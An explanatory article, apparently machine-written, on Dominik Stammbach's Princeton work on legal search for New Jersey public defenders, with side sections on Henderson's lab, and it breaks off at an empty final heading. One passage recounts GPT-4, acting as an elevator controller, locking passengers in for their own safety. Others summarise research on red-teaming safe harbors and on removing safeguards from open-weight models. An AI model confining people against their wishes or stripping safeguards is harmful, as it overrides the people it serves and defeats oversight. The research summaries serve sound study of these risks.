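# Dominik Stammbach's research at Princeton on language models for legal text and the evaluation of legal AI

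## Stammbach's research and the lab it belongs to

Dominik Stammbach is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He builds and tests language models for legal work, mainly with public defenders in mind, the lawyers the state provides to criminal defendants who cannot afford one. A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and can write new passages or sort and compare existing ones. Tech Policy Press' short biography, *Dominik Stammbach*, still listed him in August 2026 as a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He works there in the lab of Peter Henderson, a computer scientist with a law degree.

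Stammbach worked on other subjects before law. In an April 2025 interview with Princeton CITP, he said that he started university in 2014 torn between computer science and the humanities, and that NLP was "sort of a random choice" that combined a bit of both. He took his doctorate at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, under Elliott Ash and Mrinmaya Sachan. His web page from those years lists papers on automated fact-checking, greenwashing (companies' inflated claims about their environmental record) and identifying the heroes and villains in a story. The fact-checking work involves much the same task as his later legal work, which is to find the passage in a large collection that bears on a given statement.

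### What lawyers need from language technology

Stammbach wrote two papers on law before Princeton, both with Ash, Robert Mahari of MIT and Harvard Law School, and Alex Pentland of MIT. In one of them, *The Law and NLP*, Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023) argued that legal NLP researchers were building things lawyers had little use for while many people went without legal help. They cited a finding that low-income Americans get inadequate help, or none, with about 92% of their civil legal problems, and described public defenders as systematically overworked and short of resources.

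To find out what researchers were working on, the four read 171 papers that cited a 2020 overview of legal NLP and sorted them by aim and audience. Only 10% were mainly interdisciplinary, and just one law review article had cited the overview. The most popular task, with 20% of the papers, was legal judgment prediction, in which a model predicts a court's ruling from the facts of the case.

They objected to that task because researchers usually take the facts from the court's own opinion, and a judge typically writes the opinion with an outcome in mind and presents the facts to support it. A model that predicts well from those facts may have learned how judges justify rulings rather than how the law applies to a dispute. They also considered automated judgments ethically dangerous, since biased ones would harm litigants and could erode trust in the courts. They left room for narrower uses,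 such as imitating a particular judge's habits so that a litigant can plan around them. Stammbach has since come close to that use in a study of simulated justices, which Princeton CITP credits to Kylie Zhang, Nimra Nadeem, Lucia Zheng, Stammbach and Henderson.

The count is weak evidence about the whole field. The 2020 overview presents judgment prediction as one of the main tasks, so papers that cite it probably over-represent that task. A review of academic papers also misses whatever companies build in private, as the authors concede. However, the argument about slanted facts does not depend on the count.

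The paper's ideas about what to build instead came partly from a survey of more than 50 senior attorneys from 17 countries who had attended a Harvard course for leaders of law firms. They identified legal research and reviewing and drafting documents as key needs. The respondents were not lawyers for the poor, and the authors did not treat them as representative of the profession, but two of the resulting proposals describe much of what Stammbach did next. The first was that search tools should find the specific passage a lawyer needs, because lawyers cite passages and a whole opinion can run to many pages. The second was that firms should be able to search their own confidential files from past cases and draft new documents from what they find. The OPD Resource Library, which Stammbach and Henderson launched in July 2026 with the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (NJOPD), provides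 the search part of the second proposal for a public office.

### How a model searches legal text

American courts follow precedent, so lawyers look for sentences in earlier opinions that support their arguments. The older way to automate this search is to match keywords. BM25, a standard method, ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It fails when a passage expresses the query's idea in different words, which is common in law.

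Search with a language model uses embeddings to match texts that are worded differently. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. Training adjusts these lists until texts with similar meanings lie close together, like points on a map. If f(q) is the embedding of a query and f(p) that of a passage, a common measure of closeness is the dot product f(q) · f(p), which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The system can compute the embeddings of all stored passages in advance, so when a lawyer types a question, it only has to embed the question before comparing. Finding stored passages in this way, or by keywords, is called retrieval.

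This search is fast because the model converts each passage into a list of numbers before anyone asks a question, but the conversion can lose details that matter for that question. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower and more exact model that reads the query and a candidate passage together and scores the pair. Running it over millions of passages would take far too long, so it only reorders the best few dozen or hundred from the first search.

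The second of the two early papers, *LePaRD* (Mahari, Stammbach and colleagues, 2023), offers a test of how well this works on law. Federal judges constantly quote earlier opinions, and the researchers treated each quotation as a search that an expert had already carried out. They found 15.8 million quotations of more than five words in 1.7 million published federal opinions. Using the citations in each opinion, they traced about 4.3 million of these quotations to their source, which gave them 1.8 million different passages, each one sentence long. Every example in the dataset pairs one of these sentences with the text, normally up to 300 words, that the judge wrote just before quoting it.

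In Diamond v. Chakrabarty, a 1980 patent case, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress, not the courts, must define the limits of patentability. It then quoted Marbury v. Madison (1803) on the duty of judges to say what the law is. The model receives the remark about Congress and has to find the sentence from Marbury.

The table shows the share of test examples for which the right passage appeared in the first ten results. One column is for searches of the 10,000 most-cited passages and the other is for searches of the 50,000 most-cited.

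| Method | 10,000 passages | 50,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 19.5% | 13.5% |
| General-purpose embeddings | 17.7% | 10.7% |
| The same embeddings after fine-tuning on LePaRD | 44.8% | 25.9% |
| Classifier built on a model pretrained on legal text | 47.7% | 25.2% |
| Classifier built on a small general model | 59.1% | 39.3% |

Without fine-tuning, the embeddings did slightly worse than keywords. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data for the task, more than doubled their score. A model evidently has to learn from legal examples how a judge's argument is linked to the sentence it calls for. Some links are pure convention. For example, courts use "play in the joints" for things the First Amendment lets a state do about religion but does not require, and the words themselves don't indicate the topic.

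The best scores came from classifiers, which treat each passage as a separate label and learn to predict it from the context. Classifiers are better suited to a benchmark than to practical use, because whenever a court issues a new opinion, someone has to update or retrain the model before it can return a passage from that opinion. An embedding system only needs to embed the new text and store it. Classifiers also need several examples per label, and 64% of the passages in LePaRD have a single citation. Even the 59% score comes from the easiest version of the task, which includes only the most famous passages. All of the models were small by 2023 standards, as the authors said, and the figures are now an older baseline.

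A licensed attorney checked 100 random examples from the dataset and judged that in 99 the context was enough to show why the quoted passage was relevant. But the scoring accepts only the passage that the judge actually quoted, even though another might have served as well, and better models will not remove this limit. A judge's paragraph also poorly represents what a lawyer types into a search box. *LePaRD* came out in August 2024 in the proceedings of the main computational linguistics conference. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), a later paper from the Princeton group, compares American legal search datasets and lists LePaRD as having neither real user queries nor manually verified answers. Stammbach's later work in New Jersey aimed to supply both.

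### Searching versus writing an answer

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot answers a legal question by composing new text, a few characters at a time, from patterns it has learned, and nothing in that process guarantees that a case it cites exists. A hallucination is a false statement or invented citation that a model presents as fact. In the best-known early example, Mata v. Avianca in 2023, an attorney relied on ChatGPT for a brief, a written legal argument filed with a court, and the brief cited cases that did not exist. The problem has continued with later models. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, profiled Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations and other invented material.

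Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines the two activities by retrieving documents and then having a model write an answer from them. Mahari and colleagues saw several advantages in it for lawyers. The citations can come from a store of real cases, an office can add new decisions without retraining anything, and a lawyer can inspect the retrieved passages and discard bad ones before the model writes. They said that RAG reduces the risk of hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. The model still writes the final text and can misstate a real case.

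Plain retrieval cannot invent a case because it only returns text that is in the collection. But according to the same paper, it can still return a passage from a decision that a higher court has since overturned, a passage from a court whose rulings do not bind the court hearing the case, or a side remark that has no binding force.

This difference explains most of what Stammbach said about his own choices in the 2025 interview with Princeton CITP. He does not expect errors to go away. He said that language models are surprisingly good in many areas and surprisingly bad in others, and that readers cannot tell when to trust the output because it looks much the same either way. He concluded that one should look for uses that can tolerate mistakes rather than try to fix every mistake. He considers tasks with a high tolerance for error suitable for automation, but not critical tasks.

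Search was his main example of a use that tolerates errors. Lawyers in legal clinics and public defenders' offices constantly have to find relevant precedent, and they usually do it by hand, with keywords. He said that if a better search tool fails, at worst it returns nothing, and the lawyer can search again with different words.

That is too generous to search, at least as he put it in conversation. A lawyer can tell that a search has failed when it returns nothing, but if it returns ten plausible passages and misses the decisive one, a lawyer in a hurry has no reason to run it again. Search still has an advantage, because the lawyer reads the actual source. A bad result can waste the lawyer's time or lead them to miss an argument, but it does not put a fictitious case in front of a judge. The thing to measure is therefore how often a tool misses the decisive passage, which requires real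 queries with answers that a person has checked.

Asked about public policy, Stammbach said that recommendations were not at the core of his research and that he had no strong views on them. He hoped to have an indirect effect by working with public agencies to find out what they need from language technology and what is missing, and perhaps by releasing datasets so that other people can make progress. He did not claim that his own search system would be the best possible. He again rejected the idea of automating public defense in August 2026, in *Why public defense should incorporate AI carefully*, which he wrote with Henderson.

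### The lab's research on rules for AI

Henderson is an assistant professor of computer science and public affairs with a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, both from Stanford. His interests are broader than Stammbach's. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Peter Henderson* describes two directions in his research: building safe and capable AI systems, and using law and policy to steer AI toward good outcomes. Stammbach's projects apply AI to law, while much of the other research in Henderson's lab, POLARIS (Princeton Language+Law, Artificial Intelligence, & Society), applies law to AI. Stammbach is not an author of any of the works described from here on.

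*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when developers govern a model with written rules. It starts from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method in which developers write a list of principles. A model uses the principles to criticize and revise answers, and a model also judges which of two answers fits a principle better. Those judgments become training data. Henderson and his coauthors compare writing the principles to legislation, applying them to the work of a court, and training to enforcement. Most technical research has focused on the training, but if a principle is vague, training reinforces whichever reading the judging model adopted.

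To illustrate this, they told GPT-4 that it was running an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple now wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked the couple in for their own safety. The text of the laws doesn't settle whether GPT-4 obeyed or violated them.

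Legal systems limit such ambiguity in several ways. Agencies turn vague statutes into precise regulations, precedent ties judges to earlier readings, higher courts review lower ones, and judges share canons, which are conventional rules for reading a text. The paper finds few equivalents in AI training and tries two substitutes.

It first measures disagreement among a panel of reasonable interpreters, who each decide whether a model's response complies with a rule. The measure is the Shannon entropy of their verdicts, −Σ P(y) log P(y), where P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. For five interpreters, a yes-or-no question and base-2 logarithms, a unanimous verdict scores 0, a 4–1 split about 0.72 and a 3–2 split about 0.97.

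The panel consisted of five open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They judged real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, on equal treatment and on desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was above 85%. One dissenter out of five is a low threshold for disagreement, but judgments of this kind are used in training.

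One remedy is to tell the judges how to interpret the rules. The researchers took the five rules with the most disagreement and 5,000 conversations, and tried 12 instructions modeled on legal practice, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following the rule's broad purpose. For all five rules, disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the judges had no instruction. Almost any instruction helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A single model interprets it in each of the 12 ways, and a second step repeatedly revises the wording to bring these interpretations closer together, much as an agency clarifies a statute. The researchers report that this also made judgments significantly more consistent.

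The reading instructions were tested on only the five most contested rules, so their effect on the other 51 is unknown. The paper's theoretical argument that narrowing the set of permitted readings cannot raise entropy is also false in general. For example, if eight of ten interpreters say yes and two say no, keeping two from each side raises the entropy from 0.72 to 1. The paper does include the caveats that the effect holds on average and that some instructions failed to help. A larger limitation is that entropy measures consistency, not correctness. Five judges who all read a rule narrowly agree perfectly and may all be wrong. Princeton CITP (2025) announced the paper with a blog post and a policy brief, so the group evidently also wanted an audience outside computer science.

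*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) proposes law as the source of the rules a model should follow. Henderson is one of 17 authors from many institutions, and the paper is a survey and research agenda with no new experiment. It describes three ways to use law in designing AI systems. First, a system can comply with the content of legal rules, for instance by refusing to make fraudulent claims in an advertisement, whether or not the statute formally applies to software. Second, it can use methods of legal interpretation in situations that its instructions do not cover. The survey places the work of He and her co-authors in this category. Third, designers can use legal concepts as a blueprint for addressing problems of trust and cooperation.

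Companies now write most of the rules that models follow, often with little public input. The main argument for legal alignment is that law is more legitimate, because democratic legislatures and courts make it through procedures the public can see and contest. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound that other approaches to safety and ethics can add to, and they separate it from regulation of AI companies, which they also support. The survey lists many difficulties. Somebody has to decide whether to apply the law of the user's country, the developer's country, or the place where the servers are. Criminal law often depends on intent, a concept that may not fit a machine. Somebody must also choose a method of interpretation, and the results on 56 one-sentence rules suggest that this choice is a large part of the problem.

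### Outside testing and open models

None of this helps much if nobody outside a company can check how its model behaves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) addresses that problem. Henderson is the last of its 23 authors. Red teaming here means deliberately looking for flaws in a released system. At the time, the leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited most research into sensitive flaws, and companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Some companies ran access programs for researchers, but this let them choose who examined their systems.

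The authors asked companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, as long as researchers followed the company's policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep people acting in bad faith from claiming the same protection, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits vouch for researchers, or could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The evidence that fear was holding research back came largely from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that people in that group were worried but gives little indication of how much research went undone.

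Open-weight models mostly remove the access problem, because a researcher who runs one on a laptop has no account that can be suspended. Running a model on its own machines also appeals to an office with confidential files. But the developer loses control of a model once others can download it, and anyone who does can try to remove its safeguards. Henderson's group has worked on this problem for some time. Xiangyu Qi was first author and Henderson last author on two papers from 2024, one on how shallow safety training can be and the other on how to test whether safeguards on open-weight models last.

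More recent work concerns open models trained on biological sequences. Developers of these models have begun to leave out data that could help someone do harm, and *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) offers a framework for evaluating whether that precaution works. It finds that filtering the data may not be enough on its own to keep a harmful capability out of a released model. Princeton CITP, in a post shared with the company Scale AI, lists Henderson, Zifan Wang, Seth Donoughe and Mantas Mazeika among the authors.

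Other groups see more promise in filtering. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) concludes that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into language models. The two results may be compatible, since they concern different kinds of model and tamper resistance is a matter of how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), from a team that includes researchers at Oxford, still called the robust protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem.

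## A search tool for New Jersey's public defenders

### What defenders wanted from AI

The Princeton group interviewed 17 public defense professionals from across the United States to find out what public defenders would use AI for. The researchers held 14 conversations between March 2025 and March 2026, some with more than one person, using a list of prepared questions but leaving room for other topics. The August 2026 article by Stammbach and Henderson draws on these interviews.

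Ten of the 17 (59%) had not used AI professionally. The obstacles they described were cost, restrictive office norms, the risk to confidential information and the poor quality of the tools. Nine called the output unhelpful or unreliable. One had asked for the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a case in which an earlier trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial and did not address that question.

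The researchers divided the job into five areas, and the interviewees saw very different prospects for AI in each.

| Area of work | How far AI could help | Uses the interviewees suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence investigation | Most | Transcribing recordings, finding a key moment in a video, removing duplicate records |
| Legal research and writing | Somewhat | Surveying the law of many states, finding a way into a new topic, editing |
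| Client communication and support | Somewhat | Putting letters into plain language, drawing flowcharts of the legal process |
| Courtroom representation | Little | Preparing a cross-examination or an opening statement |
| Defense strategy | Little | Brainstorming, listing the pros and cons of an option |

Sixteen of the 17 wanted help with evidence. One had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates, and another described prosecutors handing over 12 hours of video, perhaps ten of them unrelated to the crime. Defenders often cannot review all the evidence, so they use the police report to decide what to watch, but the report may be incomplete or slanted.

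Many of the public defenders interviewed said that legal research and writing took up relatively little of their time. When they draft a motion, they usually start from a template or an old motion shared by colleagues. The OPD Resource Library speeds up this process, but it doesn't help with the mass of evidence. New Jersey's governor announced the project almost a year before the interviews began, so the interviews cannot have prompted it.

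Seventeen people is a small sample, and the researchers found defenders hard to recruit. Those who agreed to talk about AI may also have had stronger views on it than their colleagues. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of needs and objections that exist, but the percentages could be quite different across the profession.

### Why the office chose search

The office also considered having a model answer legal questions directly. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's retrieval-augmented generation tool, after giving it a small set of relevant briefs. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* reports problems in 66% of the answers. Some contained hallucinations, such as invented citations, or pointed to the wrong source. Others missed the nuances of the legal context, or were incomplete, wordy or off topic.

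The 66% overstates how often an answer was dangerous, because it counts both wordy answers that take a lawyer an extra minute to read and invented precedents that can damage a client's case. Search also made errors. When defenders rated passages during the tool's development, they marked about a third as irrelevant. But a lawyer can dismiss an irrelevant paragraph at a glance, whereas finding one false citation in a fluent answer requires looking up every citation.

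The pilot is also old for this field. The authors give neither its date nor the model version, but it almost certainly took place before November 2025, when the head of the office was already describing the search tool in public. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 66% is a poor guide to how a current one would perform. Running the same 100 queries again would cost little and give a better estimate.

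Newer products deal with part of the problem by giving the model real cases to consult. In 2026 Anthropic connected its assistant Claude to CourtListener, a free database of court opinions that the nonprofit Free Law Project maintains. LawNext's *Legal Research for Everyone Inside the CourtListener Claude Partnership* (2026) credited the connection with significantly reducing the risk of asking a general assistant about the law. In August Google Cloud (2026) announced a similar connection for Gemini Enterprise for Legal. These are product launches, not tests, but the connections should make invented cases rarer. They may not stop a model from misstating real cases. One interviewee said that the AI features of Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases, produced text that sounded reasonable but often cited opinions that did not support it.

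The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender still uses generated text in other tools. According to its *FY 2026 Year in Review*, the office's attorneys use AI research tools inside commercial databases to summarize opinions, compare legal standards and verify citations. It is also piloting AI that organizes discovery, the evidence the two sides must share before trial, and builds timelines from it. The discovery pilot is closer than the library to what the interviewees most wanted. The NotebookLM pilot therefore led to a fairly narrow decision not to build the office's own tool around generated answers.

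### Past briefs or case law

Princeton and NJOPD also considered a search over all New Jersey and federal case law. It would have let lawyers find precedent directly, but it could also have returned opinions that courts no longer follow. The paper cites an estimate that appeals courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. This is only a rough measure of the risk, because a court can also overrule a precedent years later in a different case. Commercial databases warn lawyers with a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated each opinion. The Princeton group had no citator and considered detecting overturned cases automatically to be an open research problem.

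They chose the office's own appellate briefs instead. A brief by an experienced defender sets out a legal issue, the arguments on it and the cases that support them. NJOPD already encouraged lawyers to start from one when a case fell outside their specialty.

Old briefs can also rely on outdated law. If a brief from 2005 relies on a case that a court overruled in 2015, a search will still return the brief when its subject matches. The library lists newer briefs first, and its collection includes internal documents and directives with alerts about overturned cases. But the alerts are separate documents, so a lawyer who opens an old brief still has to check its citations.

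Stammbach and Henderson have also contributed to a public search tool for case law. Gao (2025), in *Semantic Search API Now Live!*, lists both among the volunteers who helped Free Law Project add search by meaning to CourtListener. The feature was at first available only to people building their own software, and it reached the public website in May 2026. Gao (2026), in *Semantic Search Is Now on CourtListener*, thanks them again but doesn't specify what they did. A search for "tenant evicted for having a dog" can now find an opinion about a landlord who removed a renter for violating a pet policy. Users can put words in quotation marks to add a keyword search, and they can still filter by court and date. Gao also reports that Free Law Project is preparing an open-source citator, which New Jersey lacked.

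### From a question to a highlighted page

The library contains 2,896 briefs from the past 25 years, 168 internal documents and 351 public directives. A language model split them into about 140,000 paragraphs, with breaks where the subject changes.

A defender types a question or a few keywords. The system compares the query's embedding with those of the stored paragraphs and by default returns five paragraphs, each with its source's title and filing date. The New Jersey Office of the Public Defender (2026) explained at the launch that users can check a result by opening the original PDF, where the tool highlights the relevant section.

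One defender asked whether consent to a search is valid if the police stopped the car illegally. A relevant passage argues that officers prolonged a stop unlawfully and then sought consent without reasonable suspicion, so the court must suppress the evidence. It cites the federal and state constitutions and the leading cases. A lawyer with a similar case gets most of an argument from it, along with the authorities to check.

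The ranking does not yet account for whether a brief helped its client, so a losing argument from last year can appear above a winning one from five years ago. The authors mention that a later version might use this kind of information.

The tool does generate some text. A model writes a short summary of the legal issue and the facts for each result, so that the user can decide which briefs to open. The designers took several steps to keep lawyers from relying on these summaries:

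- The instructions tell users to treat a summary only as a guide to whether a document is relevant.
- Each summary stays hidden until the user expands it.
- A disclaimer in large bold type then warns that AI wrote the summary and that it may be incomplete, wrong or hallucinated.
- The page's code blocks copying and pasting of the summary.

A determined user can still get around these measures by retyping the summary. The more likely risk is a lawyer in a hurry, who will now find it easier to open the brief than to copy the summary. Users can still copy text from the briefs, because the tool is meant to help lawyers reuse them.

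### Confidentiality and open models

The models run inside New Jersey's state government infrastructure, and only the office's attorneys and staff can use the library. These restrictions are meant to preserve attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a lawyer and a client from disclosure. Even a short query can reveal what defense a lawyer is considering. In *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026), Stammbach and Henderson warn that material a defender submits to a commercial model could fall outside the privilege, and that a court could then require its disclosure.

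If an open-weight model runs on the office's or the state's machines, no outside company receives the query. Search suits this setup because embedding models and rerankers can be small. Stammbach and Henderson released their legal models partly so that other offices could build closed systems like this. An office saves on subscriptions but still has to pay for hardware and for people to maintain it.

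Local hosting does not remove every restriction. Two interviewees said that prosecutors hand over some unredacted evidence, such as bank records or warrants that identify informants, only if the defense agrees not to share it outside the office or submit it to an AI system. Such an agreement may rule out even a model on the defender's own laptop. These agreements apply to evidence, which defenders most want help with, and much less to a library of old briefs.

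### Announcement, launch and claims of time saved

The project took more than two years to reach the whole office. Phil Murphy, then governor of New Jersey, announced his support for the partnership at a summit on April 11, 2024. Stammbach and Henderson write that the tool then went through several rounds of testing with defenders, and that deploying it required help from the New Jersey Innovation Authority, the state's Office of Information Technology, the defenders' own IT staff and engineers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The office launched the library on July 8, 2026.

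The library finds passages that a lawyer can draft from, but it does not do the drafting. Press coverage did not always make this clear. Law360's *New Jersey Public Defender Debuts Novel AI Research Tool* called it a "brief drafting tool", and a state task force on AI had earlier described it as a way to draft briefs efficiently.

Jennifer Sellitti, who heads the office, told an OECD roundtable on access to justice in November 2025 that gathering the core legal arguments for a brief once took hours and now takes seconds. This is the boldest claim about the tool's effect, but Sellitti made it eight months before the launch, about an earlier version with presumably far fewer users. The office's annual review also says the library saves valuable time, but gives no figure. It adds that the library replaces "Frankenbriefing", the practice of piecing a brief together from outdated or scattered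 files, and that the quality of a client's defense should no longer depend on which of the agency's 66 offices handles the case.

Sellitti is a partner in the project and has good reason to want it to succeed. The testimony still has some value, because Sellitti knows how the office works and the claim about gathering arguments is plausible. A search engine returns paragraphs in seconds, but the lawyer then has to read them, check that the cases are still good law and adapt the argument to the client's facts. Sellitti said that lawyers still verify all results. The time saved on a whole brief must therefore be smaller than "hours to seconds" suggests, and it is an even smaller share of a defender's week if research and writing are as minor a part of the job as many interviewees said.

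The Princeton paper measures whether defenders found the returned passages relevant. Passages must be relevant to save lawyers time, but measuring the time saved would require comparing similar briefs that lawyers wrote with and without the library. Effects on case outcomes would be even harder to measure, because outcomes also depend on the strength of the evidence, the judge and the prosecutor's offer, and any effect of a better search would probably be small by comparison.

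### Should other offices prepare for AI?

In their August 2026 article, Stammbach and Henderson used the New Jersey project to argue that public defense offices should start preparing for AI now. They think AI will affect most knowledge work, including public defense, and that the benefit of being ready very likely outweighs the cost. They do not expect every office to build its own tool. As a first step, they recommend that an office appoint an AI officer to work out what the office needs, write internal policies and plan for the long term. The officer would also help in dealing with vendors, because the office could judge their products by its own needs.

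The recommendation is modest and sensible. More than half of the interviewees mentioned specific commercial products or contracts that other offices had signed, so many offices will have to decide whether to buy a tool even if they have no strategy. New Jersey's project depended on a university, two other state bodies and outside engineers, so a small office would find it hard to copy. An AI officer costs much less, though an office with an overwhelming caseload would still have to take that person's time from other work. The article does not estimate the costs that the benefits are expected to outweigh.

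The article's reply to skeptics is less convincing in places. It argues that the risks defenders fear, including hallucinations and breaches of privilege, mostly apply to generative AI and chatbots, and that rejecting all AI because of them is too simplistic. Hallucinations are largely confined to generative tools, but confidentiality risks are not. A vendor's search engine receives a lawyer's query just as a vendor's chatbot does, and the query's confidentiality depends on where the system runs and who controls it. New Jersey's tool keeps queries confidential because of how it is hosted. An office that concluded from the article that retrieval is always safe could buy a search tool that exposes confidential information.

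The distinction between search and generation is also little help in judging the uses the article proposes next, which are finding relevant stretches of body-camera video and flagging passages in thousands of pages of evidence. A tool can miss the one minute of video that would have helped the client, and the lawyer can only discover the omission by watching the rest. Defenders who already use such tools search AI transcripts for keywords and then check the matches against the recording, which catches false alarms but not omissions. It may be fairer to compare the tool with a defender who never had time to watch most of the footage, and by that standard an imperfect tool could still be a large improvement.

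Interviewees who teach law students were especially worried about over-reliance. They feared that young lawyers who get their research from a machine will not learn to gather information quickly or to respond when something unexpected happens in court. Another concern was that people under time pressure will accept output without questioning it. The library's safeguards address this for AI summaries, but people also tend to trust real briefs, probably more than they trust summaries. Lawyers copied old motions long before the library existed. The library may improve what they copy by making good examples easier to find, but it may also spread outdated arguments to more offices.

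Stammbach and Henderson share their critics' concern for defenders' relationships with clients, and quote with approval an interviewee's remark that "clients have a right to counsel, not to machines". They also write that, according to Sellitti, defenders now have more time to sit across the table from clients. But in ABA Journal's *New Jersey introduces 'first-of-its-kind' AI tool for public defenders*, Sellitti's remark is conditional. If Sellitti can automate the mundane work, lawyers get the opportunity to spend more time with clients. Whether they do depends on how the office uses the hours it saves. The annual review describes rising caseloads, so the office could easily use the time to take on more cases.

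## A benchmark and models for legal search

### What defenders searched for

While the OPD Resource Library was in development, experienced New Jersey defenders tested it in three rounds. They entered 194 queries and could mark up to five returned paragraphs per query as relevant or irrelevant. They rated 85.6% of the paragraphs and found 66% of those relevant. The ratings give a fair idea of how much of the tool's output was useful, but they don't measure how many useful paragraphs the tool failed to return, because the defenders never saw those.

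The queries are short, averaging about nine words, and vary widely. One defender typed only "803(c)(27)", the number of a New Jersey hearsay rule. Another asked, "Is state v. pena-flores still good law?" The Princeton group sorted the queries by purpose in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*. Most were for a standard, rule or doctrine, for material on a broad topic, or for a legal argument.

The researchers also noted which kind of search each query calls for. Embeddings suit most of the queries, but many defenders typed keywords because they are used to databases that match them. Keyword queries did worst, with unhelpful results 38% of the time.

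The query "reverse 404(b)" shows a typical failure. Rule 404(b) restricts evidence of a person's other crimes or bad acts, which prosecutors usually offer against the defendant. In the reverse case, the defense offers evidence of someone else's bad acts to suggest that this person committed the crime. A passage about the ordinary rule shares almost all its vocabulary with a passage about the reverse one, so its embedding can lie very close to the query's even though it deals with the prosecution's evidence instead of the defense's.

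A few queries need more than one search. One defender asked whether any published New Jersey opinion had addressed Counterman v. Colorado, a US Supreme Court case. To answer, a system would have to find every published state opinion citing the case, read them all and judge whether they discuss its main arguments. The researchers call this agentic search, which the library doesn't do.

### From private ratings to a public dataset

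The office's briefs are confidential, so the group could not release the defenders' ratings with the paragraphs they rated. Instead, it built the PD dataset, which keeps the real queries but replaces the private collection with public documents: 505 briefs from appeals argued between 2023 and 2025, and 351 state directives. A language model split these documents into 96,032 paragraphs. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, describes this work.

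Nobody can read 96,032 paragraphs for every query, so the researchers narrowed them down in steps:

1. For each query, they collected the 100 closest paragraphs according to NV-Embed, a large embedding model, and the ten best keyword matches. If defenders had marked paragraphs in the private collection as relevant, they added the ten public paragraphs most similar to each of those. This gave 110 to 160 candidates.
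2. A GPT-4 model discarded candidates that looked irrelevant. A reranker that the group had fine-tuned on the defenders' ratings put the rest in order.
3. The researchers read up to seven of the top paragraphs and decided which would help a defender who had typed that query. Half of these annotators had finished law school or were attending it.
4. Another model, Gemma 4, removed names and other details that could identify the parties.

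The final dataset has 170 queries with 543 relevant paragraphs, an average of 3.2 per query. The group dropped queries that contained personal information and queries for which the models had rejected every candidate. The dataset therefore has no queries for which the collection contains nothing useful, a situation lawyers often face.

Gemma made 147,044 replacements. The researchers checked 50 paragraphs by hand and found no personal information left in the 25 that Gemma had not changed. In the other 25, about a third of the replacements were unnecessary, mostly of the names of judges or organizations. The eight models the group compared ranked in the same order with and without anonymization, and no score changed by much more than a point.

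### How the models scored

The main measure is Recall@5, the share of a query's relevant paragraphs that appear in the first five results, averaged over all queries. The group chose five because the library shows five results by default. If a query has three relevant paragraphs and two are in the first five results, its Recall@5 is 2/3. Recall@1 counts only the top result, so it cannot exceed 1/3 for the same query.

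The table gives Recall@5 for eight embedding models as their developers released them, without further training. The first four have under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the others have about four to eight billion.

| Model | Private NJOPD data | PD dataset |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| E5-base-v2 | 27.4% | 25.2% |
| E5-large-v2 | 29.6% | 27.4% |
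| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 30.9% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 36.8% | 34.2% |
| E5-mistral-7b-instruct | 42.0% | 32.6% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 51.9% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 40.2% | 37.1% |

NV-Embed's 51.9% on the private data is inflated. The first version of the library displayed the five paragraphs that NV-Embed ranked highest, and the defenders rated those. For queries from that period, NV-Embed had found every paragraph recorded as relevant, so its recall is 100% by construction. On the PD dataset, NV-Embed drops to fourth place.

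The best score on the PD dataset, 37.1%, probably understates how useful the results would be to a lawyer, because the scoring treats every paragraph that the researchers did not review as irrelevant. Appellate briefs repeat the same doctrines, so a model can return five helpful paragraphs and score zero because the annotators had approved five others. This is probably the main reason the score seems low when defenders found two thirds of the tool's results relevant, though the collections also differ. The score also doesn't measure how often a search misses the one decisive passage, since all relevant paragraphs count equally.

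The models are also getting old, as the newest of the eight dates from 2025. The group did not test an agent that searches repeatedly and reads the results.

### Why existing legal datasets did not help

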